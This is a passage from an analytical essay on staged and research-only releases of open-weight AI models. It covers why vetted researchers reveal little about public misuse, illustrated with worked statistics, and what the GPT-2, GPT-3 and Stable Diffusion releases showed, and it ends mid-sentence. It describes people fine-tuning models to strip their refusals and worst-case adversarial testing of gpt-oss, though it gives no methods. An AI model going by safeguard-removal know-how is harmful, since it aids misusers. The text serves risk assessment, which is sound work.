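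A ceiling can also rise after release, because the tools used with the weights improve even though the weights stay the same. This makes the cybersecurity result less reassuring. If gpt-oss had failed because it lacked rare knowledge, an attacker would have needed to find that knowledge and teach it to the model. But it often failed because it didn't keep track of time or stopped too soon, and someone may later write software that corrects some of those failures. A developer can repeat the test with new tools, but can't withdraw the released weights if the result is bad.

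Novices in particular can do more with a model after other people have fine-tuned it. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Even if the start-up means no harm, a novice could download its version and benefit from data and skills they could never have obtained alone. A test of what a novice could do alone therefore gives an upper limit only until someone better equipped releases an improved version. OpenAI treated this case as outside the scope of its study.

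How far the result falls below the danger level also matters. If a model does badly even after experts have trained it, moderate improvements in tools or data may not make it dangerous. There was less room for error in biology, because the fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3, which had beaten human experts on most of the tests.

### Who would retrain a model, and why?

A worst-case test can show that retraining is possible and what it achieves, but not who would do it, for what purpose or how often. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found some built specifically for malicious tasks. Researchers could have predicted from laboratory tests that such models would be easy to make, but not how many people would download them, or how many would use them to commit a crime and how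 many for help with a violent novel.

A fraudster can download one of these versions instead of training his own. In the first section's product, this raises $c$, the share of people who can make the model do the task, to nearly 1 for any task within the model's ability.

Many misusers, such as the dating-app studio and the scam centres described earlier, wouldn't need to fine-tune a model, because it can already do what they ask and doesn't refuse. Researchers who fine-tune a model for biology and hacking would therefore miss these uses.

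The opposite problem arises for the rarest and worst misuse. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker willing to spend a million dollars on making gpt-oss dangerous, and they could measure roughly what that attacker would get without knowing whether such a person exists. Even an alarming score won't lead to an attack if nobody tries, but if a single group succeeds with a biological weapon, it may not matter that everyone else who downloaded the model used it to write code.

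## What does it mean if no misuse is seen during the stage?

Fine-tuning can show what people could get from a model, but not who would try to get it. A developer might hope to learn something about who would try from how recipients of the weights behave. Suppose 500 vetted researchers hold the weights for three months and no misuse comes to light. The developer can truthfully announce that it saw none, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, and people may conclude that the public wouldn't misuse the model either.

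Seeing no misuse during the stage is weak evidence about what the public would do with the weights. The vetted researchers would have very little reason to misuse the model. The developer chose people who seemed unlikely to do so, which excluded most potential misusers before the stage began. The group is also small, and serious misuse is probably rare enough that even 500 random members of the public would include nobody who committed it. If a misuser did get through vetting, they could run the model on their own hardware, where the developer wouldn't see what they did. The developer has a list of everyone who should have the weights, but the list doesn't show how they use them.

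### Selection bias

Selection bias arises when people's chance of being in a sample depends on something related to what the researchers want to measure, and it can be large even when nobody intends it. The UK Biobank, a health study, invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and 5.5% took part. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that these volunteers were less likely than the general population to smoke, be obese or drink every day. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* found that 4.4% of them reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the population eligible to join, although the volunteers were about three and a half years older on average. An estimate of how common poor health was, based on the volunteers alone,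 would have been less than half the actual rate.

A developer that vets researchers tries to keep misusers out, so if the vetting works at all, its sample should be more biased than that of the Biobank, which didn't try to keep ill people out.

Adding researchers of the same kind wouldn't help. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) points out that larger samples tend to reduce errors due to chance but not selection bias. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, gives an example from early 2021. A survey of American Facebook users collected 250,000 responses a week but overestimated the share of people vaccinated against COVID-19 by 17 percentage points. An online panel that followed good survey practice came close to the official figure with about 1,000 responses a week.

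How much an unrepresentative sample matters depends on the question. Chiolero says that researchers usually need a representative sample to estimate how common something is, but generally consider it less critical for finding out whether one thing causes another. He calls this distinction debatable. Five hundred unrepresentative researchers can find out whether fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, because the result doesn't depend on the character of whoever runs the training, but not how many people would do it to commit a crime.

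### Carrying a result from one population to another

Statisticians have worked out when a result from one group of people applies to another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) describes applying the results of a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at any given age in both cities, an analyst can estimate the effect in New York by averaging the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population.

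A developer could try the same with misuse. Let $w_g$ be the share of the public that belongs to group $g$, and $m_g$ the share of that group who would misuse the model. Then

$$\text{public misuse rate} = \sum_g w_g\, m_g$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 99.9% of the public have no wish to do serious harm with a model and never would. The other 0.1% would like to, and one in ten of them would go through with it. The public misuse rate is then one in 10,000, and all the misuse comes from the 0.1%. The research-only stage can confirm that people with no wish to do harm don't do any, which was already expected. It provides no data on how many people do want to do harm, or on how they would behave.

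Pearl and Bareinboim deal only with differences that arise naturally between populations, and leave aside those that researchers create by choosing a sample. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, cover both, and several of the conditions they list fail in a research-only stage:

- Every kind of person whose behaviour might differ must have some chance of getting into the study. Statisticians call this condition positivity. Vetting aims to reduce a misuser's chance to zero.
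- People inside and outside the study who look alike on everything the researchers measured must respond alike, a condition known as exchangeability. A developer can measure skill, equipment and nationality, but a security researcher and a ransomware seller may match on all of these. They differ in what they want to do, and nobody can measure that reliably.
- Taking part in the study must not change how people respond, and one person's result must not depend on how many others take part. Recipients have signed an agreement and know that the developer has their names. After release, people also use each other's modified versions, so a novice among a million users can do things that a novice among 500 cannot.

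Degtiar and Rose also describe how patients who suffer severe side effects can drop out of a trial, leaving only patients who had none. Similarly, a recipient who starts to misuse a model can stop sending progress reports.

Researchers can sometimes correct for selection bias by giving extra weight to the kinds of people their sample has too few of. This worked fairly well for age in the UK Biobank, where the volunteers' average age was 59.5, the eligible population's was 55.9, and the weighted average was 56.2. But the correction was possible only because some younger people had volunteered. If a sample contains no misusers, weighting can't correct for their absence because there is nobody to give extra weight to.

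*Transportability without positivity* (2023) discusses what to do when a study has no data on part of the population. Researchers often narrow the question to the people they do have data on, but this leaves the original question unanswered. A developer who did this would learn only how other researchers who could pass its vetting would behave. Researchers can also ignore the characteristic that sets the missing people apart. This is safe only if that characteristic has little effect on the result, and a wish to do harm greatly affects misuse. The paper proposes simulating the missing part of the population. For misuse, the simulation would have to rest on evidence from outside the stage, such as crime figures or threat reports.

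### How little 500 people can show

As a hypothetical example, suppose one in 10,000 public users would commit serious misuse with a model. Among 500 recipients just like the public, the expected number of misusers is 0.05, and the chance that there are none is $0.9999^{500}$, or about 95%. Among a million people who download the model after release, the expected number is 100.

Suppose also that before the stage, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that release would bring misuse at this rate, and a 70% chance that it would bring none. If release would bring misuse, the developer still has a 95% chance of seeing none during the stage. If it wouldn't, the developer is certain to see none. By Bayes' rule, which says how far a new observation should change a belief, the chance that release would bring misuse is now

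$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.951}{0.30 \times 0.951 + 0.70 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

Three months without a case have lowered the estimate from 30% to 29%.

Even that overstates what the absence of misuse shows, because it assumes that the developer did no vetting and would notice every case. Suppose vetting keeps out nine misusers in ten, and the developer would notice only one case in five. The number of cases it can expect to see falls from 0.05 to 0.001, so seeing none leaves its estimate at 30.0%. If vetting kept out every misuser, the absence of misuse would be no evidence about the public, however many researchers took part.

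A developer that doesn't want to start from a guess like 30% can use the rule of three, which medical researchers apply when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. It gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing. If a share $p$ of people would misuse the model, the chance of no cases among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

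because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 500 people without a case, the upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore about 0.6%. At that rate, a million users would include 6,000 misusers. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the developer would need a far larger group. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* puts the number at 30,000 to 50,000 people without a single case, depending on whether one wants to be 95% or 99% confident.

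The limit of 0.6% applies only to people like those 500, and only if someone would have noticed any case of misuse. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the developer would notice only one case in five, the limit rises to 3%. Similarly, *Missing data as data* points out that hearing from 99% of a city's residents that they haven't had a burglary is much better evidence of a safe city than hearing it from 10% and getting no answer from the rest.

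Drug trials have long had this problem. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* calls pre-approval trials "too small, too short, and too homogeneous" to detect many side effects. In *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, Ueda (2026) reviews the evidence on a widely used class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. In one analysis, 64 of 69 trials of these drugs reported no cases of an eye condition that can cause blindness, but the condition is so rare that this didn't settle whether the drugs cause it. Many of the trials also excluded people at high risk of suicide or with a history of pancreatitis, so they often couldn't show whether the drugs were safe for the people most likely to be harmed.

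Once a drug is on the market, researchers can use health registers to study many more patients, including people the trials left out, but nobody keeps a register of what people do with a downloaded model.

### Why a clean capability test is stronger evidence

Suppose the developer runs a capability test that would flag 80% of models whose release would bring serious misuse, and 10% of other models. These figures are invented too. The 10% might include capable models that nobody happens to misuse, or that add nothing to the tools criminals already have. If the test doesn't flag the model, the chance that release would bring misuse falls from 30% to

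$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.20}{0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.90} \approx 0.09$$

If the test does flag the model, the chance rises to about 77%.

| What the developer finds | Chance of this if release would bring misuse | Chance of this if it wouldn't | New estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misuse among 500 people just like the public | 95% | 100% | 29% |
| A clean capability test | 20% | 90% | 9% |
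| A capability test that flags the model | 80% | 10% | 77% |

The developer has found nothing in either of the first two rows, but the clean test is much stronger evidence that the model won't bring misuse. A clean test is four and a half times as likely for a model that won't bring misuse as for one that will, while seeing no misuse among 500 people is almost equally likely for both. To learn as much from watching people as from the clean test, the developer would need to observe about 15,000 people just like the public and notice every case. If it kept out nine in ten misusers and noticed one case in five, it would need about 750,000 recipients, which would be close to a public release.

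The test is more efficient because testers can ask the model for dangerous help themselves, as often as they like, instead of waiting for a rare misuser to turn up. They also test the same weights that the public will download. Pearl and Bareinboim's method is to mark every mechanism that might differ between two populations, then work out which results still carry over. If every mechanism might differ, no results carry over. A model produces an answer from a given input in the same way for a researcher and a criminal, so findings about that process carry over. Findings about how researchers choose to use the model don't, because criminals have different reasons for using it.

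A thorough test also covers versions of the model fine-tuned to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this kind of worst-case testing before release as a priority for open-weight models.

The 9% estimate also depends on how good the test is. If the testers only sent prompts to a model that refused to answer, they might flag 30% of the dangerous models instead of 80%, and a clean result would lower the estimate only to 25%. A second, equally good test that also came back clean would lower it from 9% to about 2% if the two teams' mistakes were independent. They won't be if both teams use the same questions and fine-tuning methods. Developers can't easily measure how good their tests are, because they would need to compare the results for many models with the misuse that followed each release.

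### Misuse that needs no new capability

A man who wants to send hundreds of threatening messages to his former partner doesn't need a model with unusual abilities, so a test for help with viruses or hacking doesn't measure anything that would limit him. If the test flags 10% of models whether or not their release would lead to more harassment, a clean result is equally likely either way. The developer's estimated probability that release would lead to more harassment therefore stays at 30%, although the same result lowered its estimate for serious misuse to 9%.

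Testing for harassment directly would not solve the problem, because practically every current language model can write a threatening message once someone has removed its refusals. The test would show that the model can be used for harassment, which the developer already knew, but not whether releasing it would lead to more harassment. The scam centres and the dating-app studio described earlier also relied on abilities that most models have. The harm from this kind of misuse depends mainly on how many people want to do it and how convenient the model is.

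Harassment may also be much more common than one case in 10,000 users. If one user in 100 would use the model for harassment, 500 people just like the public would include about five of them. The chance of seeing none would be less than 1%, so an absence of cases would be strong evidence that harassment by the public wouldn't be this common. A group of 500 is therefore large enough to reveal common misuse, and the main weaknesses of the research-only stage are that the developer has vetted the users and can't see most of what they do. If vetting keeps out nine in ten of those who would harass someone, and the developer notices one case in five, the chance of seeing none is about 90%. Seeing none would then lower a 30% estimate that harassment is this common only to 28%. The victims might complain to the police or a social media company, but they probably wouldn't know which model wrote the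 messages.

### What if a recipient does misuse the model?

Casper and colleagues list the chance to monitor for unexpected uses among the benefits of releasing a model in stages. If a vetted recipient misused the model and got caught, the developer would have proof that someone can misuse it in that way, and might learn of a method that none of the testers had thought of. A developer could reasonably delay a release because of a single serious case.

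But one case doesn't give the developer a misuse rate for the public. At 95% confidence, one case among 500 people is compatible with any rate from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. A million users would then include between about 50 and 11,000 misusers, and that range applies only to people like the recipients. If vetting works, the public rate should be higher than the rate among recipients, but the developer can't tell how much higher. One case could mean that the public contains many misusers or that the vetting was careless. The misuser may also be unusual, because a criminal who lies to get an unreleased model, or looks for a leaked copy, is probably more determined than most people who would misuse the model after release.

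It can also be hard to show that the model made any difference. Ueda describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which the investigators, who didn't know which patients had received the drug, judged five deaths to be related to the treatment, but three of those patients had received a placebo. Similarly, a recipient who commits fraud with an unreleased model might have committed the same fraud with an older one.

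Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and use them to spot possible problems. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using these reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Many cases go unreported, and regulators generally don't know how many people took the drug. A developer running a research-only stage knows how many people it gave the weights to, but it can't count the cases of misuse it missed.

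## Did research before earlier releases foresee the misuse that followed?

Developers can judge how far to trust pre-release research by comparing what researchers expected people to do with earlier models with what people then did. Three releases allow a rough comparison: OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), and Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion (2022). GPT-2 came closest to having a research-only stage, because OpenAI let outsiders study the full model for months before it published the weights.

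### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. It could write about a page of fairly coherent text, though users needed a few tries to get a good sample. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the malicious uses the company could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and automating spam and phishing.

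Because of these worries, OpenAI withheld the full model and published a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. EFF, a digital rights group, complained the same month that the company was hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

OpenAI then published larger versions in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In May it also said it was sharing the two largest versions, before their public release, with outside partners, who came to include the four research organisations named earlier. According to Solaiman and colleagues, partners got the model itself under an agreement, an interface for generating text with it, or both.

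Each partner studied a different question. Cornell asked whether readers would believe GPT-2's text, and the University of Texas at Austin asked whether software could detect that text after the model was fine-tuned. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model rather than how people might misuse it. Only the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre started from a particular kind of misuser. No partner studied spam, phishing or impersonation as a business, although OpenAI had put all three on its list in February 2019. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, acknowledged that staged release might not reveal every use of a model, and suggested that a neutral third party choose who gets early access so that the testers cover more uses.

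### What Cornell measured

Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72, and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said these results made it more inclined to release the full model, because the full model's text seemed only slightly more convincing than text from the 774-million-parameter model, which people could already download.

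About 200 people rated each model, and OpenAI had generated all the texts from one news story. The gap of 0.19 between the two largest models was not statistically significant. That could mean the gap was small or that the survey was too small to measure it, so it helps to work out roughly how precise the survey was. Suppose individual ratings had a standard deviation of two points, which is an assumption. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 is then

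$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{200} + \frac{2^2}{200}} = 0.2$$

The true gap would probably be between about −0.2 and 0.6 points. On that assumption, Cornell had fairly good evidence that readers would not find the full model's text much more credible, at least for this one story. The gap of 0.65 points between the two smaller models is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

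OpenAI said in August that an earlier Cornell study had instead made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. In the study, published in *Foreign Affairs*, readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate a real disinformation campaign, so the result applies to a model working with a human editor.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different baselines. The August result came from comparing GPT-2 with a newspaper, and it suggested that the technology could deceive people. The November result came from comparing the full GPT-2 with a slightly smaller version, and it suggested that one more release would make little difference. OpenAI had created the November baseline by publishing the smaller, 774-million-parameter model in August.

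Neither study tested articles in a real news feed. A propagandist first has to get people to look at an article, and a survey skips that step because the researchers give readers the article.

### What Middlebury found about extremists

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on writing from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They prompted each version for about 50 texts and analysed the vocabulary and topics. The texts used the language of the ideologies, which showed that someone with a collection of extremist writing could make GPT-2 produce more of it.

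No extremists took part, and nobody tested the texts on an audience, so the Middlebury researchers couldn't know whether a jihadist recruiter would think the texts were any good, or whether a teenager on an extremist forum would read them to the end. They wrote that such actors "may be able to" use the model in this way, which leaves open whether the groups have the skill and the equipment. OpenAI's release announcement said that extremist groups "can use GPT‑2 for misuse", which sounds as if someone had checked, although the only people known to have done it were counter-terrorism researchers with access to an unreleased model.

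In introducing its paper, the Middlebury Institute made a bolder forecast, that sophisticated language models "will likely become one of the main tools in extremists' information arsenals". It reasoned that the most radical communities are among the earliest to adopt new information technology. That argument comes from the history of extremism, and the experiment's couple of hundred generated texts add little to it. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that GPT-2 could write in such groups' style, so this wouldn't hold them back.

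OpenAI released the full model anyway. Middlebury's result was a reason for caution and Cornell's was a reason for release, and OpenAI didn't publish a rule for weighing them.

### Where "no strong evidence of misuse" came from

In November OpenAI also said that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". That assessment came from its own monitoring of the three smaller versions of GPT-2 it had already published, not from the partners. In August it had said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans.

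Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no malicious code, instructions for misuse or actual cases of it. The people in these discussions seemed to know little about machine learning. The previous section's objection that vetting removes the misusers doesn't apply to this group, because anybody could download the smaller models. That makes it a much better group to watch than vetted researchers.

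But OpenAI could see very little of what that public was doing. Governments and professional criminals don't usually discuss their plans on open forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-level groups are harder to monitor. OpenAI also couldn't reliably recognise GPT-2's text. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

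The target was so demanding because people wrote most of the text online in 2019. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 10,000 out of a million social media posts, and that the detector caught 95% of them but also wrongly flagged 5% of the human posts. It would flag 9,500 of GPT-2's posts and 49,500 human ones, so only about one flagged post in six would be synthetic. At 99.9% accuracy in both directions, about nine in ten would be. OpenAI therefore could not have relied on its detector to find GPT-2's output on a social network, and a spammer who didn't disclose using the model would probably have escaped notice.

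The observation also covered weaker models and a short period. The public had the 774-million-parameter version for less than three months before OpenAI released the full one. Someone who wanted to use it for a spam business might not have had it working by then.

Even so, OpenAI (2024) later told the US government that not seeing significant misuse "gave us the confidence to openly release the full model weights". Another reason to go ahead was that other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

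MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating, and that they had helped it anticipate possible malicious uses. That seems fair if "possible" means what people could do with GPT-2, which the partners helped OpenAI understand better. OpenAI still had to use its judgment to predict what people would actually do with the model.

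### GPT-3 and the misuse that OpenAI could see

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and offered the model through an API from June 2020, partly because it couldn't easily predict how people would use its models and wanted to be able to withdraw access if a use proved harmful. Outside researchers therefore tested GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers, so it isn't an example of a research-only stage with weights. OpenAI could still compare forecasts of misuse with what its users did.

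Many of those forecasts concerned propaganda. McGuffie and Newhouse, who had worked on Middlebury's GPT-2 study, tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's academic access programme. They gave it prompts based on extremist narratives and on the ways extremists talk to one another, and found it much better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text. They considered OpenAI's precautions strong, but said that extremists would probably weaponise a model like this with little experimentation if it had no safeguards. They worried most about unregulated copies.

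CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tested GPT-3 on six disinformation tasks in 2021, mainly with states such as China and Russia in mind. The model was good at short pieces. Given a few tweets that denied climate change, it wrote more of them, and with some human help it could write divisive messages aimed at particular groups. It was worse at long articles in the style of a named newspaper, and the researchers got better results by fine-tuning GPT-2, whose weights they could download. Drew Lohn, one of the researchers, wasn't sure how many propagandists would want long articles.

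OpenAI had made influence operations a priority too. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for "a much wider range of purposes" than disinformation. Its two examples, spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, had featured less prominently than disinformation in OpenAI's early risk assessments. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

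Forecasters can be judged on the harms they listed or on the harms they prioritised. OpenAI's February 2019 list included spam, so medical spam was hardly a new idea, but OpenAI had written its rules and built its detection systems mainly around political content and malware. A forecast that names ten possible harms will usually include the one that happens, but it helps a developer prepare only if it also gives some idea of which harms will be common.

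Racist role-play is a harder case. A person can do it without sharing the text with anyone, so it may break OpenAI's rules without being misuse in the sense of deliberately harming someone. Researchers studying how models could be used to hurt other people had little reason to test for it.

OpenAI also changed its mind about how propagandists would use GPT-3. Earlier influence operations had paid people to write long misleading articles, so the company limited the length of GPT-3's output. A later pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which could amplify misleading content, might be the greater danger. This counts in favour of outside research, since CSET had found GPT-3 most capable at short posts and Lohn had doubted the demand for long ones.

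OpenAI's account refers to "hundreds of actors" but doesn't give a total or say how many were spammers, propagandists or anything else. The company may have caught more spammers because spam is easy to recognise, while a covert campaign is meant to look like ordinary political writing. On the other hand, OpenAI built its systems to detect political content, which should have tilted the cases towards propaganda. Other kinds of misuse still stood out, which makes the finding more convincing.

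For most of this period, people had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3, and OpenAI reviewed what they planned to build. These checks were looser than the vetting of four research partners, but they still meant that the early users were not a random sample of the public. Hundreds of them misused the model anyway, and OpenAI found out because it could see their requests.

### Were the propaganda forecasts wrong, or early?

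OpenAI's reports from two years later make the GPT-3 case look less damaging to the experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five campaigns that the company had disrupted in three months. Two came from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one from a commercial firm in Israel. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and debug code. In October, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January, not all of them influence campaigns.

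States and hired propagandists did use language models, much as CSET had expected. One of the Russian campaigns posted short political comments on Telegram, the kind of task GPT-3 had done well in CSET's tests. The worry about long articles also had some basis, because the Iranian campaign generated them for its website.

The campaigns seem to have reached hardly anyone. OpenAI rated them on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which ranks a campaign's impact from 1 to 6. None scored above 2, the rating for a campaign that posts on several platforms but doesn't spread into real communities. Some operators carelessly published the model's refusal messages along with their propaganda. All five campaigns also used material that AI hadn't written, such as manual posts and copied memes.

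These ratings deserve some caution because OpenAI was assessing harm from its own product and could rate only the campaigns it had caught. It may have missed campaigns with careful operators and large audiences. OpenAI also says its models often refused to write what the operators wanted, so the same people might have done more with an open-weight model. But if the hard part of propaganda is finding an audience, we would expect low ratings. Cornell and CSET had tested the writing, which language models made easy.

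Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, compares AI forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is still unlikely to get the date right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). On this view, the people who worried about propaganda in 2019 were early.

That defence works better for a forecast about language models in general than for a decision about one model. If OpenAI had held back GPT-2 until influence operations began to use language models in earnest, it would have waited for years. Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20. The campaigns of 2024 used later and far more capable models on OpenAI's servers, so they don't show that publishing GPT-2's weights did any harm. A developer deciding whether to release a model this year needs to know roughly when a harm will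 arrive and whether that model will contribute to it, and the "early" forecasts were wrong about both.

The record on extremists is similar, though thinner. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of the internet, analysed 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and extremist spaces and concluded that these groups were at an early stage of adopting AI and used it mainly to speed up existing work. ADF Magazine's *From deepfakes to chatbots terrorists embrace AI to spread propaganda* (2025) reports that a group affiliated with al-Qaida offered workshops on using AI for visual propaganda, and that terrorists make realistic fake images of injured children and invented attacks. Broekaret and Clarke, who studied the Islamic State's use of technology, expect AI to make likely harms such as propaganda only moderately worse, but warn that small gains in efficiency can add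 up.

Middlebury was right that extremists would adopt generative AI. Its forecast gave no date or measure, so whether generative AI has become "one of the main tools" is a matter of opinion. Much of the material extremists later made with it is also visual, and Middlebury had tested a model that produced only text.

### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI gave researchers early access to Stable Diffusion in August 2022. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the company first released a hosted model and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

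In twelve days, researchers can find out whether an image generator will produce nudity or violence, but they can't do the kind of work OpenAI's partners did on GPT-2, let alone run a trial with volunteers. After the leak, as with LLaMA, early users' findings could no longer affect the release.

Casper and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image models later became the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists* cites a count by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material. The charity found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark web forum in one month. DailyAI's article doesn't specify which models made the images, so the figure doesn't show how many came from Stable Diffusion.

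People could see that sexual imagery was a risk without early access to the model. Older tools had already been used to make fake sexual pictures, and OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 announcement had mentioned deepfakes as a known phenomenon. It was harder to foresee how much easier the abuse would become once anyone could fine-tune a good image model at home and share the result. We would need a dated statement about this particular harm from someone with early access to credit or blame the researchers of August 2022. Later abuse doesn't by itself show that they missed the risk, since they may have warned the company but had no time to affect the release.

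Testers would have been unlikely to find this abuse during the hosted stage, because it depends on versions of the model that people modified after they had the weights. A tester with the weights could have fine-tuned the model on lawful pictures to see how easily it learned a new person or style.

### How much can three cases show?

In the two language-model cases, researchers were better at predicting what a model could produce than who would use it, when, or with what effect. Their tests correctly found that GPT-2 could imitate extremist writing and that GPT-3 could write propaganda tweets. In forecasting misuse from those tests, they assumed that people with a motive would soon use the models and that convincing text would find readers. They based those assumptions on their knowledge of propaganda and extremism, and access to the models did little to test them.

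Three cases can't establish a success rate. Even if researchers had been right about all three models, their true success rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, because $0.37^3$ is about 0.05. The cases also aren't independent, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 came from the same company and Middlebury studied both. The cases are also famous, and people may remember a release because a forecast about it failed or because serious misuse followed. A model that researchers found harmless and that was released without incident is unlikely to become a case study.

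Warnings can also lead developers to prevent the misuse they predict. OpenAI feared political misuse of GPT-3 and built rules and detection systems to stop it. If fewer propagandists used the model as a result, the forecast would look mistaken partly because OpenAI had acted on it. McGuffie and Newhouse had predicted weaponisation only "in the absence of safeguards", and GPT-3's history can't test that prediction because OpenAI never offered the model without them. Once a developer has released open weights, it has fewer ways to prevent the predicted misuse. Before release, it can delay or cancel, but then nobody finds out whether the warning was right.

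A proper test would require researchers to examine a model's weights, record what misuse they expected, and then compare that with reliable information on how the public misused the model. For GPT-2, there was research but no reliable information on misuse. OpenAI had at least some of that information for GPT-3 because it kept the weights on its own servers. Stable Diffusion's weights reached the public and serious abuse followed, but the early-access period lasted less than two weeks.

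## How could the missing evidence be gathered?

Because OpenAI could see people's requests to GPT-3, it found out that some were using the model for medical spam. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could see such requests by first hosting the model for the public for a few months. It could also redesign the research-only stage to provide more evidence of how people unlike the researchers would use the model.

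### Monitored public access

Thinking Machines proposed a staged release of this kind in July 2026, when it explained its release of Inkling. A limited group first uses the model through an API. The company then opens the API to everyone and monitors its use, next offers hosted fine-tuning, and may eventually publish the weights. Thinking Machines runs a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, so the proposal also suits its business.

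Most of the early access in the proposal is for law-abiding users. Defenders can use it to find weaknesses and patch their systems, as a small group of trusted organisations did with Claude Mythos Preview under Anthropic's Project Glasswing. With fine-tuning access, they can also build tools. For example, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Monitored access for the general public is instead meant to show how people might misuse the model once the controls are gone.

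A developer that hosts a model for anyone to use can observe fraudsters whom vetting would exclude. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who sold stolen payment-card records and also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, which he searched automatically for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. A vetted security researcher might have thought of searching apps for keys, but could not have shown that somebody was doing it on this scale.

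Monitoring is worse at showing how much difference the model made. Anthropic tries to judge whether AI made each operation faster, larger or deeper than it would otherwise have been, but nobody can observe the same criminal doing the same job without AI. The laboratory trial with novices did have a comparison group, but its participants were not criminals.

The number of accounts a company bans is a poor guide to the number of misusers. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. But it also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude in countries it doesn't serve. A developer that wanted to estimate misuse would have to sort the bans by what people had done, and count each person once, even if they had opened several accounts.

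### Hosted fine-tuning without a filter

People using a hosted model with its usual safeguards can't remove its refusals, so their behavior doesn't show what they would do if they could. Casper and colleagues therefore expect a developer rehearsing an open release to leave the fine-tuning data largely unrestricted. If a fraudster uploads 500 scam conversations and the service rejects them, the developer learns only that he tried. If it accepts them, the developer can see whether he uses the fine-tuned model every day or gives up after an hour because it is no better than the original.

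The danger is that the developer would train a model for a criminal. Thinking Machines accepts that fine-tuning access permits worse misuse than an ordinary API, but considers it less risky than releasing the weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. But a developer who follows Casper and colleagues' reasoning would have to relax some of those guardrails to learn anything, and would then rely on spotting misuse and stopping it in time.

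A provider that reviews suspicious accounts the next morning may find out what happened too late to prevent it. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, they took about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the harm in question. Let $h$ be the harm that the developer permits by leaving the data unrestricted, $H$ the harm that would follow an open release, and $q$ the chance that the developer sees something during the stage that leads it to prevent that later harm. The unrestricted stage is worthwhile only if

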